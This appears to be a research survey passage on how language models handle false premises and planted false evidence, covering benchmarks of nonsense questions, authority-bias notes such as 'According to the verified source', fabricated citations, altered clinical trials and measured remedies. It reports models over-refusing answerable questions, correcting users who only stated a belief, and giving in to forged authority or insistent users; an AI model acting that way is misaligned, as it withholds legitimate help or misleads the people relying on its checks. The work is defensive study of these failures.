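| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% |

Some developers' models have improved quickly. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, every model accepted such questions at least half the time. Size alone doesn't explain the differences between models, since DeepSeek V3.2 has more parameters than Qwen 3.5. Arena's explanation is that developers can train the ability directly.

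Extra reasoning did not reliably help, and Arena reports that it made most model families outside Anthropic worse. Its chart of the harm includes only models that got worse, so it can't show how large the typical effect is. Sathyanathan and colleagues found gains instead, probably because the tasks differ. Reasoning about the Sphinx can bring up a fact that contradicts the claim, but there is no stored fact about invoice fonts and earnings. A model reasoning about that question may invent an analysis, which is roughly what Arena suggests.

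#### No sensible questions

All 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that called every question nonsense would score 100%. heise online's *Medical False Statements* describes a similar problem in a test where the medical model MediPhi accepted none of the false statements because it refused to answer almost anything. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* describes a related flaw in a test of social understanding. Every story involved someone who had said something tactless out of ignorance, so a model that always assumed ignorance would get full marks.

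A low score on BullshitBench is still informative. GPT-4o mini failed to object clearly to 98 nonsense questions, and its answers to control questions wouldn't change that. A high score, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6's, is harder to interpret. The model obviously doesn't refuse everything, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often it objects to strange but sensible questions. Most real questions are sensible, so mistaken objections can far outnumber correct ones, as they did in the earlier estimate for OLMo-3-7B.

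Good controls would be easy to write. A control for the invoice question could be how much of the variation in earnings came from prices and how much from the number of units sold. The vocabulary and structure would stay the same, so only a model that understood the question could accept one version and reject the other.

The grades also depend on how a model responds, not just on whether it notices the false premise. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the method, argues that the score rewards a plain refusal to engage as well as detection. An amber reply may have identified the fault and then answered the nearest sensible question, which some users would prefer. Part of the critique's evidence is a correlation above 0.95 between a model's score and how often it agrees with a top scorer. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a top scorer gets green on nearly every question,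 so agreeing with it is almost the same as scoring well.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks first and is also one of the three judges. Models tend to favour replies from their own family, which is why Chen and colleagues chose a grader from a different developer. Averaging the three judges' scores reduces this bias but does not remove it. The judges agree on about 80% of replies, so their disagreements could affect small differences in rank but not the gap between 91% and 2%.

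BullshitBench also has no direct questions about the same material, so when a model accepts an invented framework, the benchmark can't show whether the model believed the framework existed or suspected it didn't and answered anyway.

### Correcting people who only state a belief

Models can also object when they shouldn't. Suzgun, Zou and others tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about facts, beliefs and knowledge. In some questions, a user stated a belief and then asked whether they held it. If someone writes "I believe that insulin raises blood sugar. Do I believe that insulin raises blood sugar?", the right answer is yes, because they have just said so, even though the belief is false.

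Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models released from May 2024 onwards, starting with GPT-4o, were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. The models corrected the false belief instead of acknowledging that the user held it.

Some press coverage reversed this finding. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* says that the models "systematically failed to correct the false belief". A developer who relied on that summary would train models to correct people more, which would worsen the error the study found.

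The newer models had the relevant facts and could recognize that people hold false beliefs. They verified both true and false statements with about 91% accuracy. When a belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes that...", their accuracy was only 1.6% lower for false beliefs than for true ones. They had trouble when the user held the false belief. Training that rewards models for correcting users' mistakes could explain this, although the study did not test for causes.

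So the same kind of model may accept a false premise in a loaded question but correct a user who only wanted it to acknowledge a belief. In both cases, it responds to the false claim without working out whether the sentence assumes the claim is true or only reports that someone believes it. A tool that checks medical records has to make that distinction. "The patient believes that insulin raises blood sugar" may be an accurate and important note, which the tool should leave alone. If the doctor's instructions to the nurse rely on the same belief, the tool should flag the error.

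## False evidence in documents and prompts

A false claim is hardest to reject when it appears in a document that the user wants the model to rely on. Developers often use retrieval-augmented generation, which supplies a model with documents, because the model's stored knowledge is incomplete or out of date. When a document contradicts that knowledge, they want the model to follow the document, since it may be newer. But a model that always does so will also repeat an author's mistakes and lies.

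*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes a standard division of such conflicts into three kinds: between the context and stored knowledge, between parts of the context, and within stored knowledge. A model screening documents has to find the first two, which require different abilities. If one page of a report states that an injection of insulin lowered a patient's blood sugar and another states that the same injection raised it, a model can detect the contradiction without any stored knowledge of insulin. If the report consistently treats insulin as raising blood sugar, the model has to recall the definition of insulin and favor it over the report.

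### When to believe the document

Suppose a model's training ended before anyone had tested a weekly insulin, and it reads two new trial reports.

| Claim in the report | What the model has stored | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| One injection of a new insulin controls blood sugar for a week | Patients inject insulin at least once a day | Accept it and cite the report |
| Insulin treats low blood sugar by raising it | Insulin lowers blood sugar | Reject it, and ask whether the author meant glucagon |

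Both claims conflict with something the model has learned. Bayes' rule shows why they deserve different responses:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{report})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{false})}$$

Suppose a report like this is 50 times as likely to appear if its claim is true as if it is false. If the model gave the claim about a weekly insulin a one-in-ten chance of being true beforehand, the odds become 50 to 9, or about 85%. If it gave the other claim a chance of one in a million, the report raises that to only about one in 20,000, and a typing error or a swapped name remains a far more likely explanation.

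Models don't consistently use stored knowledge to reject false claims in a prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier studies that seem to disagree. In one, models kept their stored answer 47% of the time when researchers only swapped a name in a passage. In another, models followed the context 96% of the time when it was a fluent passage written to support the false answer. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence, so a model that catches crude errors may still miss well-written ones. It also cites a study in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that required stored knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a highly plausible conflicting claim.

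### Contradictions within the text

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested whether models decline to answer when the supplied text is flawed. They started with questions that leading models could answer from the original text, then had language models introduce flaws such as contradictory facts, missing information or a premise that the passage contradicts. A model should still answer if the flaw is mild, but should decline and name the kind of flaw if it is more serious. All the flaws are in the question and the passages, so a model doesn't need to recall a definition to find them.

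One version of the test has 1,600 cases with one passage each, and the other has 1,506 cases with several documents each. The table shows averages across models.

| | One passage | Several documents |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction correctly named | 82.7% | 42.2% |
| Question answered despite a contradiction | 12.3% | 44.2% |
| Question answered when it should be | 65.7% | 54.1% |

With several documents, the models declined 55.8% of the questions with serious contradictions but also 45.9% of the questions they should have answered, so they barely distinguished the two kinds of question. Ordinary documents would probably cause fewer mistaken refusals, because even the answerable questions in this test contained a mild flaw. The two versions also draw on different collections of text, so the number of documents may not explain the whole drop.

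The models date from 2025 or earlier, and none did well on both parts of the task. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right reason for declining in 73.0% of the flawed single-passage cases but only 36.1% of the flawed cases with several documents. DeepSeek-R1 did best on the latter, with 47.4%. GPT-4o declined all but 4.3% of the flawed single-passage questions, but it also declined more than 60% of the answerable ones.

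The reason a model gives for declining can also mislead. In the single-passage version, models correctly identified 53.2% of false premises and labelled another 40.2% as missing information. A tool that sent a human reviewer only "contradiction" and "false premise" warnings would therefore leave out many false premises. Comparing two passages at a time might help with long files, though Muhamed and colleagues did not test this.

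### Clinical trials of a hammer

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, removed the contradiction within the text, so that only stored knowledge could expose the false evidence. They took 203 questions about whether a medical treatment gives higher, lower or similar results to an alternative, along with the clinical trials needed to answer each one. They then replaced the treatment everywhere, in the question and in the trials, with one of four things:

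- a made-up word, such as "blirbex";
- a real treatment, usually for a different condition;
- an everyday object, such as a SIM card or a bowling ball;
- a toxic substance, such as mustard gas.

This gave 809 altered cases. The researchers tested nine models, from open models with 7 billion parameters to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with four prompts. One prompt contained only the question. The other three added the trials, one with an instruction to be sceptical and another with an instruction to act as an experienced clinician who reviews evidence. The models could answer "uncertain".

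When the trials were in the prompt, the models gave largely the same answers for the altered treatments as for the real ones. Telling them to act as clinicians made no difference. Telling them to be sceptical produced more "uncertain" answers, but mostly for real and altered treatments alike. On average, each model's rate of "uncertain" answers was at most 13 percentage points higher for the altered treatments. Up to 80% of answers about toxic substances gave no indication that anything was wrong, and a check of 1,600 answers found no refusals.

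In one case, the altered trial compared a "hammer" with a placebo for children's ear infections. After 48 hours, 7% of the hammer group were still in pain, compared with 25% of the placebo group. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model, called the hammer "the clear winner". Qwen2.5-7B wrote "hammer (ibuprofen)", restoring a plausible drug without mentioning that the source made no sense. A user who saw only a summary with the correct drug name would not know that the document was corrupt.

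The experiment doesn't prove that the models believed hammers relieve pain. The task was to say what the trials showed, and the hammer group did have less pain. The prompt also defined "uncertain" in terms of weak or missing data and didn't mention absurd treatments. Some altered texts explained the odd word. One described "ladder" as starting HIV drugs on the day of the test, so a reader could reasonably take it for the name of a programme.

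Accepting a trial of "blirbex" is also correct, since new drugs often have names like that. Worryingly, the models treated mustard gas in much the same way. A good summary of a mustard gas trial would report the numbers and add that something must be wrong.

The models chose "uncertain" more often when they saw only the question and no evidence, but not always because they noticed anything wrong with it. When asked whether heroin raises or lowers the risk of feeding intolerance, GPT-5 mini answered "uncertain" because the prompt contained no trial data. When it could reply freely, it reported that the nerve agent sarin and ordinary support for patients worked equally well, and described results that the prompt did not contain.

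Mo and colleagues also trained a linear probe to distinguish objects from treatments in Qwen2.5-7B's internal activations, and applied it as the model processed altered trials of a "toaster". After about six mentions, the probe classified the toaster as a treatment. Mentions scattered through random sentences from medical trials did not have this effect. The model seems to have started with the ordinary meaning of the word and lost it as the evidence accumulated, though this result covers only one word in one model.

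When a language model is used to check documents, asking it for a summary is different from asking it whether the claims are true. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) supports this distinction. Larger models were better at classifying input data as true or false, but when models wrote text from false data, the main grader scored it only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than text written from true data. A second grader found an effect three to four times as large, which is still small. Models can evidently write faithfully from data that they would call false if asked.

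### A note from a "verified source"

A false claim can mislead a model without several pages of trial results behind it. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions with two possible answers. They then put one sentence before each question, "According to the verified source, the answer is [wrong option]." The last column gives the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

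| Model | Wrong without the note | Correct answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2% | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% |

Guessing between two options is right half the time. Without the note, OLMo-3.1 did no better than that, so many of its flips may have replaced lucky guesses. This explanation doesn't work for GPT-5.4, because even if all its wrong answers were guesses, a similar number of lucky guesses would make up only about 9% of its right answers.

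Some of the flipped answers were close to definitions. Qwen3.5 correctly gave the length of a furlong as ten chains, but changed its answer to eight when given the note. GPT-OSS correctly identified the Kentish Glory as a moth, then changed its answer to a bird.

Gemma-4 gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time when the note said that "one source" suggested it might be right, and about 67% of the time when the note said that a "verified source" endorsed it. A forger can easily add the word "verified", so a screening tool could strip such labels from a document, or add them only when its own software has checked the source.

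Training a model not to defer to its users may not fix this weakness. Grok 4.20's error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points when a user who claimed to be an expert endorsed the wrong answers, and by 79.6 points when the verified source endorsed them. GPT-5.4's error rate fell by 3.1 points with the user's endorsement and rose by 34.5 points with the source's. The source's note came before the question and the user's claim after it, so position may explain some of the difference.

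Kumar and Chopra also placed the endorsement in a block presented as a retrieved document, which is closer to how a screening tool would receive it. Qwen3.5's error rate was then 41.0%, down from 84.9% with the inserted note, and GPT-OSS's was 70.3%, down from 98.4%. The prompts asked for one short sentence containing the answer, which left little room to object. A tool that lets the model report a conflict might do better. Gemini's result shows that a model can follow the instructions without deferring to the note.

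### Invented articles and insistent users

In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to fabricated sources in medical conversations. They gave five open models 500 medical questions, each paired with a plausible false claim that a doctor had checked. The user made the claim either in the first message or after the model had answered correctly. In some versions, the user cited an invented journal article or an expert consensus based on invented guidelines. The table shows how often the models accepted the false claims.

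| Evidence the user cited | Claim in the first message | Claim after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99% | 8.69% |
| One invented article | 2.53% | 6.63% |
| Invented expert consensus | 3.08% | 5.67% |

Invented evidence made the models slightly more likely to accept a claim in the first message, but less likely to abandon an answer they had already given. In their written reasoning, the models spent more effort evaluating the evidence when it came after an answer. This may be because a citation gives the model something to examine, while a contradiction without evidence mainly leads it to doubt its answer.

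The pattern doesn't hold for every model. One invented article raised Qwen2.5-72B's rate of giving in after a correct answer from 7.91% to 12.55%. The two columns also aren't fully comparable, because the last one excludes questions the model initially got wrong.

Models also gave in more often when the user claimed to be a physician. After a correct answer, they gave in to 9.01% of challenges from a supposed physician and 5.05% of those from a layperson. The differences between questions were larger still. A question on which models gave in easily had about 16 times the odds of failure of an average question, while an easily swayed model had 5.6 times the odds of an average model. Someone choosing a model to screen cardiology reports should therefore test it on false claims about cardiology rather than rely on its average score on a general benchmark.

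These rates are far below those for the verified-source note. The studies used different models and questions, but how the source was used probably matters too. Here a user reported what a source had found, while the note presented the source's verdict as established.

Newer models are good at rejecting the most obvious inventions. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (October 2026), Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues had a simulated patient describe symptoms, then insist on a wrong diagnosis over three turns without adding symptoms. When the patient claimed an invented disease, Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted it as the leading diagnosis, while GPT-5.6 Luna did in 2.8% of conversations and the older Gemma-3-27B in 50.0%. When the wrong diagnosis was a real disease close to the correct one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%.

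The patients offered only assertions, so the results don't show how these models would handle a whole set of altered trials. Insistence could also harm the diagnosis without persuading the model. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 24.0% of the conversations about invented diseases, mostly to a third condition.

### Which remedies researchers have measured

Most remedies have had small effects, or effects that depended heavily on the model.

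| Remedy | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Let Claude Sonnet 4 reason for up to 4,096 tokens (Muhamed and colleagues) | Correct refusals rose by less than 1 point |
| Train on pairs of better and worse replies (Muhamed and colleagues) | Correct refusals rose by 2.8 points on average |
| Warn the model about suspicious evidence (Mo and colleagues) | Slightly more "uncertain" answers |
| Show the model its own answer from memory (Mo and colleagues) | Slightly more "uncertain" answers |
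| Put the verified answer in the prompt (Ping and colleagues) | Giving in fell from 3.73% to 1.34% in first messages, and from 7.80% to 6.30% after a correct answer |
| Remove an "authority" signal from the network (Kumar and Chopra) | Agreement with the wrong source fell from 42.7% to 5.2% in Qwen3.5, but only from 58.7% to 55.8% in Gemma-4 |

Muhamed and colleagues conclude that developers can train models to decline flawed questions. That may be right, but their comparison is weak evidence for it. The comparison covers four sizes of one model family, OLMo-2, and the training lowered correct refusals by 4 points in the smallest model.

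Instructions to abstain are also unreliable, at least with small models. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) examined 2,350 answers that three such models gave after reading misleading passages. The models repeated the planted claim in 59.6% of these answers, gave another wrong answer in 36.2%, and gave the right answer from memory in 4.3%. These figures exclude cases in which the models abstained, so they do not measure how often the instruction worked.

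When the prompt includes a verified answer, the model can compare the false claim with it instead of relying on recall. This prevented nearly two-thirds of the failures in first messages but only about a fifth of those after a correct answer. In the second case the model had already given the right answer, so its difficulty was usually keeping that answer under pressure rather than recalling it.

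Mo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash inspect the evidence and write warnings about anything dangerous or implausible. Two smaller models then read the warnings along with the trials, but still tended to follow the trials. A designer would do better to act on such a warning directly, by holding the document back or sending it to a person, than to pass both the warning and the document to another model.

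Removing the authority signal had the largest effect, but it requires access to the model's activations. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the altered models still learned from correct sources, so the models may have become less likely to follow any source. Some responses counted as corrected still stated the wrong answer and added the right one at the end. Other internal fixes may also be fragile. *Memory vs. Context?* cites work showing that attention heads that favour the context can switch to favouring memory when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

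A simpler design would withhold the document from the model for part of the check. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that models could judge many claims from stored knowledge alone, and that their accuracy with added text depended on how that text was arranged. A tool could therefore extract each claim, ask about it in a fresh conversation without the document or its source, and use ordinary software to compare the verdict with the document's claim. A separate pass over the full text could look for internal contradictions. None of these studies tested this full design. It would also flag both the weekly insulin and the insulin that raises blood sugar, so someone would still have to decide which one is a real new development.
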